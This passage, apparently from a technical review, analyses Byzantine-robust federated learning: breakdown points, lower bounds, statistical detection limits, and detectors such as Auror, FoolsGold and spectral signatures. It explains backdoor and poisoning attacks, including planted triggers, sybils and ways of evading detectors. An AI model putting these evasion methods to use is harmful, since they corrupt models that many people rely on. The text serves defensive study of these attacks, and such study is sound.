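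They therefore use a more flexible condition, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. It requires that for every possible model

V(H) ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²,

where V(H) is the variance of the honest clients' gradients and g is their average. In the example, g is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1.

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best common model, where the average gradient is zero but individual clients would still have lower losses with other models. B measures how quickly the disagreement grows, relative to the average gradient, as the model moves away from that point. B is large when a few clients have steep losses and the rest have flat ones, because the average gradient then comes from those few. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition always holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss and μ is, roughly,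 the smallest curvature of their average loss. This value is often larger than necessary.

### The breakdown point under heterogeneity

The main theorem of Allouah and colleagues assumes that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and that the clients satisfy the (G,B) condition with G above 0. Let ε be the excess loss that an algorithm can guarantee, meaning the most by which the honest clients' average loss can exceed its minimum. Then a guarantee is possible only if

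f/n < 1/(2 + B²),

and in that case

ε ≥ (1/8μ) · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

The first inequality gives the breakdown point, which is 1/2 if B² = 0, 1/3 if B² = 1 and 1/4 if B² = 2. The second implies that a share of attackers below the breakdown point can still cause an error that further training doesn't remove. The table gives the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for 30 clients.

| Malicious clients | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
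|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (10%) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 6 (20%) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 7 (23%) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| 9 (30%) | 0.75 | 3.0 | no guarantee |
| 14 (47%) | 7.0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With three attackers, B has little effect on the factor. With seven, raising B² from 0 to 2 makes the factor eight times as large. At B² = 2, an eighth attacker would push the malicious share past the breakdown point.

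The theorem is about tolerance, but it also limits detection. If a detector could always identify every attacker without flagging any honest clients, the server could remove the attackers, train on the honest clients alone and reach an excess loss of zero. The theorem rules this out for any f above 0, so perfect detection is impossible in the worst case, even with a single attacker. In that case, the attacker behaves exactly like an honest client with unusual data. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains that malicious clients are indistinguishable from honest ones with outlying losses, and it still gives 1/(2 + B²) as the highest achievable breakdown point.

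### The proof, with four clients

The proof again uses two scenarios with identical messages, but now the two candidate honest groups overlap. A case with four clients, one of them malicious, shows the idea. Client 1 pulls the model towards some value z, and client 4 pulls it equally strongly towards 0. Every model fits the data of clients 2 and 3 equally well, so their gradients are always 0.

In scenario I, client 4 is malicious, and the best model for the three honest clients is z. In scenario II, client 1 is malicious, and the best model for the other three is 0. Clients 2 and 3 are honest in both scenarios, but they have no data that could show which scenario holds. The choice is therefore between trusting client 1 and trusting client 4, and since z can be arbitrarily large, so can the error.

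This works only if the honest clients differ enough. Let a be client 1's gradient. In scenario I the honest gradients are a, 0 and 0, with a mean of a/3 and a variance of 2a²/9, which is twice the squared mean, so the condition holds with B² = 2 and G = 0. One attacker among four clients is a malicious share of 1/4, which is the breakdown point given by the formula. For general n and f, there are f clients on each side and n − 2f clients with zero gradients in between. The variance is then (n − 2f)/f times the squared mean, so with G = 0 the condition requires B² to be at least (n − 2f)/f, which is equivalent to f/n being at least 1/(2 + B²).

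Allouah and colleagues give the middle clients a nearly flat loss, ‖θ‖²/2K with K large, instead of a completely flat one. The outer groups have the steep losses α‖θ − z‖²/2 and α‖θ‖²/2. If the malicious share is at or above the breakdown point, K can grow without limit, z can grow with it, and the error grows too. Below the breakdown point, the condition limits K, so the middle clients' losses have enough curvature to pull the best model in scenario I towards 0, which keeps the error finite. The researchers then obtain the lower bound on ε by choosing a suitably large K within that limit.

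Similarly, in the digit experiment by Fung and colleagues, only one honest client had images of 1 to counter the two sybils, and the other nine could do little to correct the attack.

In the extreme case where only one of 30 clients is honest and holds relevant data, B² can be as high as 28, and a single attacker is enough to reach the breakdown point. If honest clients can differ without limit, no malicious share is small enough to tolerate. For this reason, *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* describes some bound on heterogeneity as essential to any guarantee.

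### What existing rules can guarantee

Allouah and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule has a guarantee whenever κB² < 1. By the definition of robustness, the squared error of the aggregated gradient is at most κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). If κB² < 1 and g is large, the squared error is smaller than ‖g‖², so the server's step still reduces the loss. Progress stops only when g is so small that the term κG² dominates. After many rounds, the average squared gradient is at most κG²/(1 − κB²).

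If a rule had the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 would become f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the remaining error would become G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). Both expressions match the impossibility theorem, apart from a constant in the error, so nobody can improve the theorem without further assumptions about the clients.

Real rules have a higher κ, so their guarantees stop at a lower share of malicious clients. When B² = 2, the theorem puts the limit just under 25%, but MultiKrum's κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f), so it can satisfy κB² < 1 only if fewer than 10% of clients are malicious. Another bound by Bareilles and colleagues puts Krum's κ at 0.93 or more for 30 clients and one attacker. κB² is then at least 1.87, so this proof does not guarantee that Krum converges. Either rule may still work in practice, because κB² < 1 is sufficient for convergence and may not be necessary. With NNM,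 the remaining error is of the best possible order, but the guarantee still stops at a share of malicious clients below 1/(2 + B²).

A server also can't calculate its breakdown point, because B depends on the honest clients' gradients at every possible model, and the server can't identify which gradients are honest.

### The experiment with one digit per client

Allouah and colleagues tested where robust rules fail in practice by training a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. They added one to nine malicious clients that sent gradients with the sign reversed (sign flipping). The model was a logistic regression (a classifier with no hidden layers), trained for 500 steps on a tenth of MNIST. The server applied NNM and then one of four rules: the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median or Krum.

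All four rules failed to converge once the malicious share exceeded about a quarter. The reported failure point is just above a quarter in the paper's main text and just below it in the appendix. They differ by one client, since three attackers among 13 clients are 23% and four among 14 are 29%.

The experiment is good evidence that current rules can fail far below half when the data are very uneven. It is weaker evidence for the formula 1/(2 + B²). A breakdown at a quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but Allouah and colleagues did not measure B independently and then use it to predict the failure. They did estimate G and B for a related comparison on the same kind of data, but considered only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, for which the malicious share does not exceed the breakdown point.

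There is also no single correct B for this task. Pixel values are bounded, so the differences between clients' gradients in logistic regression are bounded too. The condition therefore also holds with B = 0 and a sufficiently large G, and the theorem's limit on the share of attackers is then one half. However, the permitted error is enormous, and Allouah and colleagues found that the error bound based on G alone was too large to be of practical use. The limit of a quarter therefore depends on the choice of B and is not a fixed property of the dataset.

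The rules may also explain part of the failure. The experiment used NNM throughout, and its proven benefit does not extend to malicious shares near a quarter. A better rule might have tolerated a fourth attacker. But sign flipping is a simple attack, and a more sophisticated one might have succeeded with fewer malicious clients.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a quarter is not a general limit. Three of the ten clients (30%) were malicious, and the seven honest clients each held one data point for a least-squares regression. With NNM and the trimmed mean, training converged under each of four attacks.

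### Regression with large batches

The breakdown theorem takes B as given and does not show what makes it large or small. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives B for regression. In its linear model, each honest client's outputs depend on its inputs through the client's own true parameters θᵢ*, plus noise. In every round, the client draws τ new examples and sends the gradient of its squared error.

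The crucial assumption is that all honest clients' inputs have the same covariance, which Toso and colleagues rescale to the identity matrix. With unlimited data, client i's gradient would then be 2(θ − θᵢ*). Subtracting one client's gradient from another's cancels θ. The clients have different best models, but their losses have the same curvature, so the difference between their gradients does not grow as θ changes, and B is 0.

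With a finite batch, some clients happen to draw inputs more spread out than others, which makes their losses steeper and B positive. But B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, apart from logarithmic factors. If some batch size gave B² = 2, a batch four times as large would lower B² to 0.5 and raise the breakdown point from 25% to 40%. A batch sixteen times as large would raise it to 47%. Toso and colleagues prove that, above a minimum batch size, their guarantee holds for any malicious share below one half, provided that the rule's κ is of order f/n.

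This result is compatible with the earlier theorem. The limit 1/(2 + B²) applies when the (G,B) condition is all that is known about the honest clients, and its proof uses clients with steep losses alongside clients with flat ones. Equal covariances exclude that combination, so the new analysis identifies a class of problems in which the worst case does not occur. The earlier formula also approaches one half as B² approaches 0. The half limit still holds, because the first two-scenario argument also applies to regression.

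The digit experiment is not in this class. Images of 1s and 7s are different inputs however many a client holds, so there is no reason to expect larger batches would have kept the four rules from failing.

The other assumptions are also demanding. Inputs must be bounded, the noise must rarely take extreme values, and clients need fresh examples in every round. Phones and hospitals usually train on the same stored data repeatedly. Toso and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with clients that take several local steps or miss some rounds. The minimum batch size increases with κ. For 30 clients and a rule with the lowest possible κ, going from seven attackers to fourteen makes the minimum batch about seven times as large.

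Toso and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear models by also assuming that all honest clients have the same distribution of inputs and that the average loss has no flat regions away from its minimum. The minimum batch size then grows with the number of model parameters. Ignoring constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, a network with a million weights would need about a million new examples per client in every round.

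Even when all the assumptions hold, the final error includes a bias term proportional to κΓ, which neither more data nor more rounds reduce. Γ is the average squared distance between the true parameters of pairs of honest clients. With 30 clients, the lowest possible κ is 0.44 for seven attackers and 7 for fourteen, so the guarantee still exists when nearly half the clients are malicious, but it allows a much larger error.

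### Shared representations with personal heads

The term κΓ exists because the server fits one model to clients that need different ones. In a companion paper, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) divide the model into two parts. All clients share a representation, a network that turns an input into a list of features. Each client also has its own head, a final linear layer that turns these features into a prediction. In every round, each client fits its head to its own data, then sends the server a gradient for the representation only. The server combines these gradients with a robust rule.

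If one representation can serve every honest client, the honest gradients agree more closely as the representation improves. The lasting bias disappears from the error bound, and the remaining terms shrink with more rounds or more examples per client. However, the proof needs a starting point close to the true representation and a κ below a fixed threshold, which requires a small malicious share. The regression paper replaced such a threshold with a minimum batch size, but whether that is possible here is an open question. This result therefore removes the bias but does not extend the guarantee to malicious shares closer to one half.

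In the experiments, 50 honest and five malicious clients took part in each round, a malicious share of 9%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, each client held examples of two classes. When the defence was NNM and Krum and the attackers copied an honest client's updates, average accuracy on clients' own test data was 46% with a single shared model and 89% with personal heads. On FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters divided by writer, the figures were 70% and 92%. These gains reflect both resistance to attack and the ordinary benefits of personalisation. On CIFAR-10, a personal head can learn to choose between its client's two classes, while the shared model has to choose among ten.

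A further test on FEMNIST varied the malicious share by keeping five attackers and changing the number of honest clients. With ten honest clients, a malicious share of 33%, personal heads kept accuracy near 90%, while the shared model deteriorated sharply. The method can evidently work at shares well above 9%, at least against this one attack.

Personal heads would make some feature-based detection harder, because clients never share their last layer. Auror found its indicative features in that layer in the digit experiments. Without it, a detector like Auror would have to rely on the representation's gradients, which may separate honest and malicious clients less clearly.

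## How few attackers can be detected, and what undetected ones can do

Shen and colleagues left the lower detection limit to be measured for each dataset, but basic statistics can explain how it depends on the number of attackers and on how far their values are from those of honest clients. There is also a statistical limit on the damage that undetected attackers can do, but it applies to average error, and a targeted attack can succeed without increasing that error much.

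### The separation that k-means needs

Take one feature whose honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all clients is malicious, and their values lie at a distance D from the honest mean. K-means chooses the split that explains the most variance. Splitting off exactly the attackers explains p(1 − p)D², and cutting the honest clients in half explains about 0.64σ². On this comparison, k-means isolates the attackers only if

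D > σ√(0.64 / (p(1 − p))).

This gives 4.4σ for one attacker among 30 clients, 2.7σ for a malicious share of 10% and 1.7σ for 30%. The true distances are larger because a cut through the honest clients also leaves all the attackers on one side, so it explains part of the variance they cause. The last column of the table comes from a numerical calculation for a very large number of clients, with all attackers at the same value. Both columns are illustrations, since real features are not exactly normal.

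| Malicious share | Simple comparison | Attackers form most of the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 4.4σ | from about 5.4σ |
| 10% | 2.7σ | from about 3.6σ |
| 30% | 1.7σ | from about 1.9σ |

With 10% attackers at 2.7σ, about 70% of the participants in the smaller cluster are still honest. With 30% attackers at 1.7σ, the two clusters are almost equal in size, so a rule that flags the smaller cluster could easily flag the wrong one.

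When nobody is attacking, the two clusters are the halves of a normal distribution, whose means lie about 1.6σ apart. Auror's threshold α must therefore exceed 1.6σ to exclude features that show only chance variation. Auror uses one α for a whole dataset, but σ probably differs between features, so the same α may be too low to exclude chance variation on one feature and too high to detect an attack on another.

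Auror can still find attackers that k-means doesn't isolate on any single feature. Suppose one client in 30 is at 4.4σ on many features. On each of these features, k-means typically puts it in the smaller cluster with about a third of the honest clients. If honest values vary independently from feature to feature, an honest client is suspicious on about a third of the features and the attacker on nearly all of them, so the 50% rule identifies the attacker. This may be how Auror found its single attacker on MNIST. But the cluster centres are then only about 2σ apart, compared with 1.6σ by chance, so α has to fall within that narrow range. An honest client with unusual data is also likely to be unusual on many features.

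### Small shifts across many features

A detector can do better by combining features before it looks for outliers. Suppose an attack shifts each of 64 features by 0.7σ, which is far too little for k-means to detect on any one of them. If honest values vary independently across features, their sum shifts by about 45σ and has a standard deviation of 8σ, so the attacker is 5.6 standard deviations from the honest mean. But the server's operator does not know which features to add up, or with which signs.

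Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this combination in the direction along which the data vary most. Their method checks a single dataset for images with a planted mark and a false label. It trains a network on the suspect data, then takes each image's activations in one of the last layers. For each label, it finds the direction in which these activations vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. It then removes the highest-scoring images (1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images) and retrains the network.

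They prove a condition under which this works. Let p be the poisoned share, below one half, and let D be the distance between the mean vectors of clean and poisoned examples. Both groups have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. If

D² ≥ 6σ²/p,

then some cutoff exists that fewer than a share p of the clean examples exceed, and that fewer than a share p of the poisoned ones fall short of. Halving the poisoned share doubles the squared separation that the proof requires. The distance is 7.7σ for a share of 10%, 13.4σ for one in 30 and 24.5σ for 1%. The reason is the same as for k-means, since poisoned examples add p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the means, and this has to stand out against σ². The distances are larger than those for k-means partly because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions, and Tran and colleagues made no effort to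 find the best constants.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the method to work. Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. If their statistics for two of these attacks refer to 500 poisoned images, they imply separations of roughly 4σ and 5.6σ, below the about 8σ that the condition would require. In the main results, the method still removed all but 7 of the 500 poisoned images in one of these attacks and all of them in the other.

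Smaller attacks were harder to clean up. With 250 poisoned images, as many as 57 remained after the removal step, but they did almost no harm. The retrained model put 2.0% of marked test images into the attacker's class, compared with 1.2% for a model never trained on poisoned data.

The condition also holds for federated learning if clients' updates replace examples and the malicious share replaces the poisoned share. However, it describes whole distributions, and a server has only a sample. The version for samples requires D² ≥ 10σ²/p, a share below one quarter and a number of examples of the order of d ln n / p, where d is the number of features. A class of 5,000 images might meet these requirements, but thirty clients with 64 features do not, because chance alone gives some direction a variance above 5σ², and one attacker at a distance of 5.6σ adds only about σ². The server would have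 to choose a few informative features beforehand or collect updates over many rounds.

Differences between honest clients are a further problem because they can produce the direction of greatest variance on their own. Tran and colleagues tested a mild form of this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". The method still removed every poisoned car, but two kinds of pet are a much simpler mixture than the data of many different phones or hospitals.

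An attacker can also reduce D. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images resembled clean images of the class they were planted in. The class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The spectral method flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to check. The poisoned share can also be very small. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for a 100% attack success rate in models of program code.

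### Knowing that someone is attacking

The server can identify a single attacker only if the attacker's value is one that honest clients almost never produce. The largest of n honest values from a normal distribution is usually less than σ√(2 ln n) above the honest mean, which is 2.6σ for 30 clients and 3.7σ for 1,000. At least one honest client still exceeds this threshold in about 13% of rounds with 30 clients and 10% with 1,000. For one attacker among 30, the threshold is about half of the 5.4σ that k-means needs, so much of k-means' lower limit comes from the method rather than the data. To apply the threshold, though, a server would have to estimate σ and the honest mean from values that include the attacker's.

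With more clients, chance extremes become larger and single attackers harder to name. The server may still be able to tell that an attack is under way. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this problem for n values that are either all normal or include a share n^(−β) shifted by σ√(2r ln n). Here β, between ½ and 1, measures how rare the shifted values are, and r measures how far they are shifted. For very large n, some test separates the two cases almost perfectly if r is above a boundary, and no test does better than guessing if r is below it. The boundary is

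- β − ½ if β is at most ¾,
- (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is larger.

With a million clients, the necessary shift is about 2.1σ for 100 attackers, 3.1σ for ten and close to 5.3σ for one.

Just above the boundary, the server can detect that there are attackers but can't identify them. In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 1,000 of a million values are shifted by 2.04σ, as if they came from attackers. Without attackers, about 23 values would lie above 4.07σ, which is twice the shift. With them, the expected number is 44. The excess of 21 is more than four times the standard deviation of the count, so the server can be nearly certain that attackers are present. But about half of the 44 clients above the cutoff are honest, and the other 979 attackers lie below it, among almost a million honest clients. If the server raised the cutoff to 5.3σ to avoid false accusations, it would catch less than one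 attacker on average.

Higher criticism, the test Donoho and Jin propose, makes this comparison at many cutoffs and uses the most extreme result. The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers or the size of their shift, but it does need to know exactly how honest values are distributed, including how often they are extreme. In the example, the evidence is 21 extra values in a million, and honest clients with slightly unusual data could easily produce as many. The theory also describes what happens as n grows without limit, whereas with 30 clients there are hardly any values in the tail to count.

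Where the test works, its result is useful even if it doesn't identify the attackers, because the server can discard the round or switch to a robust aggregation rule.

### The damage possible within normal variation

Attackers must give up most of their influence to stay hidden among honest clients. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) work out how much influence they keep in a simple case. Many phone users each contribute k samples, for example of the word they meant when they made a typo, and the server wants to learn the probability of each word. A share p of the users is malicious and can send anything. Each honest user's distribution differs from the target by at most η, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of words.

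Qiao and Valiant prove that no algorithm can guarantee, with a probability above one half, an error below

2η + p/√(2k),

where the error is the sum of the absolute errors in all the probabilities. More users do not help, because the bound holds even when their number is unlimited.

Suppose there are only two possible words, each user contributes k = 50 samples, a fraction p = 10% of users are malicious, and all honest users have the same distribution. Then p/√(2k) = 0.1/10 = 0.01. If the true probability of the first word is 49.5%, the attackers can choose their samples so that the mixture of all users' contributions is exactly what it would be if the probability were 50.5% and the attackers had pushed in the other direction. They can do this because an honest user's count of the first word typically varies by 3.5 out of 50, so the distributions of honest counts in the two cases overlap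 almost completely. Whatever estimate the server produces, it is wrong by at least half a percentage point in one of the two cases.

For comparison, attackers who sent only the first word would move a plain average by about 5 points, but they would be easy to detect because an honest user would almost never produce 50 identical samples. If the server took the median of the users' rates, an attack by 10% of users could move the result by at most about 1 point. The unavoidable damage in this example is therefore between half a point and roughly one point.

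More data per client also lowers the detection limit and reduces what undetected attackers can do. With 5,000 samples per client instead of 50, honest rates vary a tenth as much, and the two indistinguishable probabilities become 49.95% and 50.05%.

The term 2η doesn't shrink with more samples or fewer attackers. If honest users may differ from the target by 2 percentage points, the two probabilities that the server can't tell apart are 47.5% and 52.5%. Most of that gap exists because the honest users might all differ from the target in the same direction, not because of the attackers.

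Qiao and Valiant also give an algorithm whose error is within a large constant factor of the bound. With 50 samples per user and one malicious user in 1,000, their proof allows an error of about 1.7 percentage points in a probability, several hundred times the unavoidable error. The proof covers only malicious shares below 1/900, and the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible words. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) and *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) are later papers on faster methods. Qiao and Valiant's result is therefore most useful for showing how the error scales, and it gives no practical error guarantee at a malicious share of 10%.

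### Attackers who look like unusual honest clients

In the example with two words, the server knows how honest users vary, since they all sample from the same distribution. Attackers can do more if the server knows only how large the honest clients' variance is. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove a lower bound for this case in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, assuming that the variance of honest clients' gradients is at most ζ² (G² in the previous section, with B = 0).

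Their proof compares two situations, and in one of them nobody is malicious. Suppose that 27 of 30 clients have identical data and the other three have gradients that differ from theirs by ζ/√p, or about 3.2ζ for p = 0.1. In the first situation, all 30 are honest, the variance is just within the permitted ζ², and the right model takes the three unusual clients into account. In the second, the three are attackers who act as if they had such data, and the right model ignores them. The server receives the same updates in both cases. Even the best compromise leaves a squared average gradient of at least

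pζ²/4

in one of them, however long the training lasts.

The error itself, the square root of this, is proportional to √p, whereas in Qiao and Valiant's problem the attackers' part was proportional to p. Reducing the number of attackers therefore helps less here. With three attackers among 30 clients, the unavoidable error is 0.16ζ, and with one it is still 0.09ζ. The condition for spectral signatures also leads to an error proportional to √p. It allows attackers to go undetected at a distance of the order of σ/√p, and a share p of clients at that distance moves the average by the order of √p · σ.

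"Undetectable" has a different meaning in this proof. The server can easily separate the three clients with k-means, because they lie far from the 27 identical ones, but it cannot tell whether they are hostile. A detector that flags them has a detection rate of 100% in the second situation, but in the first it removes the only clients with a rare kind of data.

An attacker can also copy an honest client's update, so its values are not unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, five of them malicious. In the non-IID runs, they divided the MNIST digits by class among the honest clients. All five attackers copied the same honest client. The table gives test accuracy. Centred clipping shortens updates that are too far from a reference point. The bucketing used groups of two.

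| Aggregation rule | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each entry | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The attack does little harm to the plain average because the other 19 honest clients still contribute, even though the copied client's weight rises from one in 20 to six in 25. It harms the robust rules more because they favour updates that look typical, and five copies make one client's data look typical. Most of the harm in this experiment therefore comes from how the defence handles the copies. The same rules can also fail without attackers. When all clients were honest but some digits were much rarer than others, the median reached 80.4% accuracy on non-IID data, compared with 98.8% for the plain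 average.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that no filter can remove the copies, because they are indistinguishable from a real client's updates. A server might detect that several updates are identical, but it could not identify which client sent the original, and slight differences between the copies would hide the duplication.

The lower bound does not apply if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero during training, so they differ less and less, and any remaining disturbance is easier to see. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum if the malicious share is small enough, and they consider this the realistic case for large neural networks. But their analysis covers only the model's overall accuracy. A network large enough to fit every honest client's data can usually also learn a planted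 pattern without losing accuracy elsewhere, which is what a targeted attacker wants.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

With targeted attacks, it may even be unclear what a detector should look for. A trigger is the pattern an attacker plants to create a backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

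They support this with examples and offer no formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels remained correct, and a real photograph could show a cat in a hat. Adding a hat to an image of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. To justify flagging these training images, a defender would need a reason to consider hats on cats more suspicious than any other accidental association.

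In the second example, a model behaves as though it had a backdoor, even though nobody changed the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to another image can make a model choose that class.

The hat pictures were only somewhat realistic, so a detector could perhaps have found signs of editing. The tennis ball example does not have this weakness, and it supports the main point that a model's response to a pattern does not show whether someone planted it. The argument also extends to federated learning, because if the images do not show that a client added a pattern deliberately, neither do the updates the client computes from them by following the protocol.

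Every working defence therefore relies on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how attackers can violate the common ones. Spectral signatures require poisoned and clean examples to be far apart in the network's internal representation, and an attacker who knows this can bring them closer together. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat, or that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data, which is false if those examples are correctly labelled. Methods that certify a model against any small set of changed examples assume that common features are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets also contain rare features that the model needs for accuracy, so these methods can cover only a limited number of poisoned examples without losing accuracy.

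Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's performance on examples with that feature improves when one more of them is added to the training set. To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, relabelled these images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They then compared models whose training data included different numbers of red squares.

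They assume this because, if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could exploit that feature without poisoning anything, and a defence would have no reason to remove the trigger instead of the natural feature. This limits the harm of an undetected trigger only relative to the model's existing weaknesses. A trigger that is second in strength may still work nearly every time. It may also suit the attacker better than the natural feature, because the attacker can choose a pattern that is easy to add to the inputs that matter.

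### When undetected attackers are harmless

Undetected attackers are close to harmless if honest clients have similar data and plenty of it, and if the damage is proportional to the error in an average. Typing statistics are an example, because an error of half a percentage point in a word's probability will rarely change what the keyboard suggests. The same reasoning applies to attacks on overall accuracy if clients are similar, the server uses a robust rule, and the attackers' influence does not build up over time.

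A small shift can build up over many rounds. Suppose three of 30 clients send values 2σ above the honest mean in every round. They shift the average by 0.2σ, about as much as chance variation among the honest clients does in a single round. Over 100 rounds, chance variation in the average shift falls below 0.02σ, while the attackers' shift stays at 0.2σ. Karimireddy and colleagues describe earlier attacks like this, in which a small, constant bias eventually ruined training under most robust rules of the time.

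Persistence also makes attackers easier to find. If honest clients' deviations are independent from round to round, an honest client's average deviation over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of only 0.1σ, so a client that is always 2σ too high becomes obvious. Defences that use past gradients exploit this when the data are IID. With non-IID data, honest clients with unusual data deviate in the same direction every round, so their averages stand out too.

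A targeted attack can do harm even when the average error is small, as the undetected attack on 5s in the Auror experiments showed. The harm can be greater when few honest clients hold the relevant data, as in the test by Fung and colleagues.

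## Later detectors compared on attacker share and data split

Detectors published since Auror still compare clients with each other, but they use different features and different criteria for what is suspicious. Most flag clients that differ from the rest, while some flag clients that are too similar to each other. This choice affects the minimum and maximum number of attackers a detector can handle, and which honest clients it flags when data are split unevenly among clients.

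### FoolsGold and the similarity of sybils

Fung and colleagues objected in 2018 that Auror needs honest clients to supply most of the values for every indicative feature, which an attacker with enough sybils can prevent. Their defence, FoolsGold, relies on the sybils sharing a goal. The server adds up each client's past updates, so that random variation partly cancels out, and computes the cosine similarity between the sums for every pair of clients. The similarity is 1 if two sums point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The more similar a client's sum is to any other client's, the less weight the server gives that client's next update, down to zero.

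An honest client may also resemble the sybils, especially if it holds data from the class under attack. The server therefore discounts a client's match with another client if that other client matches a third more closely, as sybils usually do.

FoolsGold sets no maximum number of sybils. With ten honest clients, each holding one digit, it stopped an attack by 990 sybils, a malicious share of 99%. This does not contradict the half limit, because the server relies on an assumption from outside the messages, that honest clients' data differ from one another and attackers' data do not. Attackers who imitated a varied group of honest clients would violate this assumption. FoolsGold also needs at least one honest client for every class.

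Fung and colleagues tested two ways of making sybils look different from one another. In the first, a pair of sybils added opposite random noise to their updates, which cancelled out in the total. The attack succeeded when the server compared all the weights, but failed when it compared only the most important tenth. When the server compared only 1%, the model's accuracy began to fall because honest clients also started to look like colluders. In the second, sybils sent poison only while their similarity was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 they avoided detection, but needed at least ten sybils for each honest client that opposed them, compared with slightly more than one under plain averaging.

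FoolsGold needs at least two attackers because it detects them by their similarity to each other, and it performed worst in the tests with only one. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, configured for a single attacker. The combination stopped a lone attacker and five sybils at the same time, which neither method did alone.

### One attacker seen over many rounds

The plots by Tolpegin and colleagues that separated honest from malicious updates seem to show much better detection at low attacker shares. Their experiments used 50 clients, so the lowest share, 2%, was a single attacker. One client could form a visible cluster because each plot combined about 190 rounds. The server picked five clients per round, so each client appeared about 19 times. Combining rounds could plausibly overcome the lower limit of k-means if the attacker keeps attacking.

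However, somebody has to look at the plot and decide where one group ends, so the method is not an automatic detector. The server also has to know which class is under attack or repeat the analysis for every class. All the tests used IID data.

When malicious clients labelled dogs as cats, the lone attacker caused no measurable drop in the percentage of dogs that the model recognised. Five attackers lowered it by 8 percentage points, and ten lowered it by 25.

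### Comparing what the models do

Clients can send very different weights for models that behave alike. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, therefore compare the outputs of clients' models. The server needs a small set of clean test data, from which it takes 100 examples of each class, and proceeds as follows:

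1. It runs every client's model on these examples and records the outputs.
2. For each client, it measures how far apart the outputs for every pair of examples are. With ten classes, this gives 499,500 distances, which describe which examples the model treats as similar.
3. It compares two clients by the correlation between their lists of distances. The higher the correlation, the closer the clients are.
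4. It gives each client a local outlier factor, which measures how isolated the client is compared with its nearest neighbours. The factor is about 1 inside a dense group, and the server flags clients above 1.5.
5. It removes the flagged clients and repeats the calculation until it flags nobody.

If the remaining clients still look too scattered, the server lowers the threshold. It learns what is normal from early rounds, assuming nobody is attacking yet.

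With this rule, unlike with k-means, a lone attacker is the easiest to find. Suppose there are ten clients, the honest ones are all a distance s apart, and the attackers are nearly identical to each other and a distance R from the honest clients. The server compares each client with its five nearest neighbours. A lone attacker has five honest neighbours, so its factor is R/s, and the server flags it if R is above 1.5s. If there are four attackers, three of each attacker's five neighbours are fellow attackers, which are just as isolated from the honest group. The factor falls to (3 + 2R/s)/5, and the server flags the attackers only if R is above 2.25s. Repeating the calculation helps if some attackers are more conspicuous than others, because removing those leaves the rest with fewer malicious neighbours.

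Zhang, Xue and colleagues assume that most clients are honest, so at most four of ten can be attackers. They prove bounds on the outlier factor, but they do not prove that detection is certain below any given share of attackers. Their argument also requires malicious models to be more scattered than honest ones, which they observed in their experiments but did not derive.

The tests used ten clients with zero to four attackers on three image datasets and two text datasets. On images, attackers added a small square to 20% of their examples, gave these the target label and trained for ten passes over the data, while honest clients trained for five. The attack took place in round 10, 20 or 30. The published results for each run are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the percentage of flagged clients that are malicious. With ten clients, each score fits only one combination of errors,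 so the counts can be recovered. The table adds them up over all datasets and rounds.

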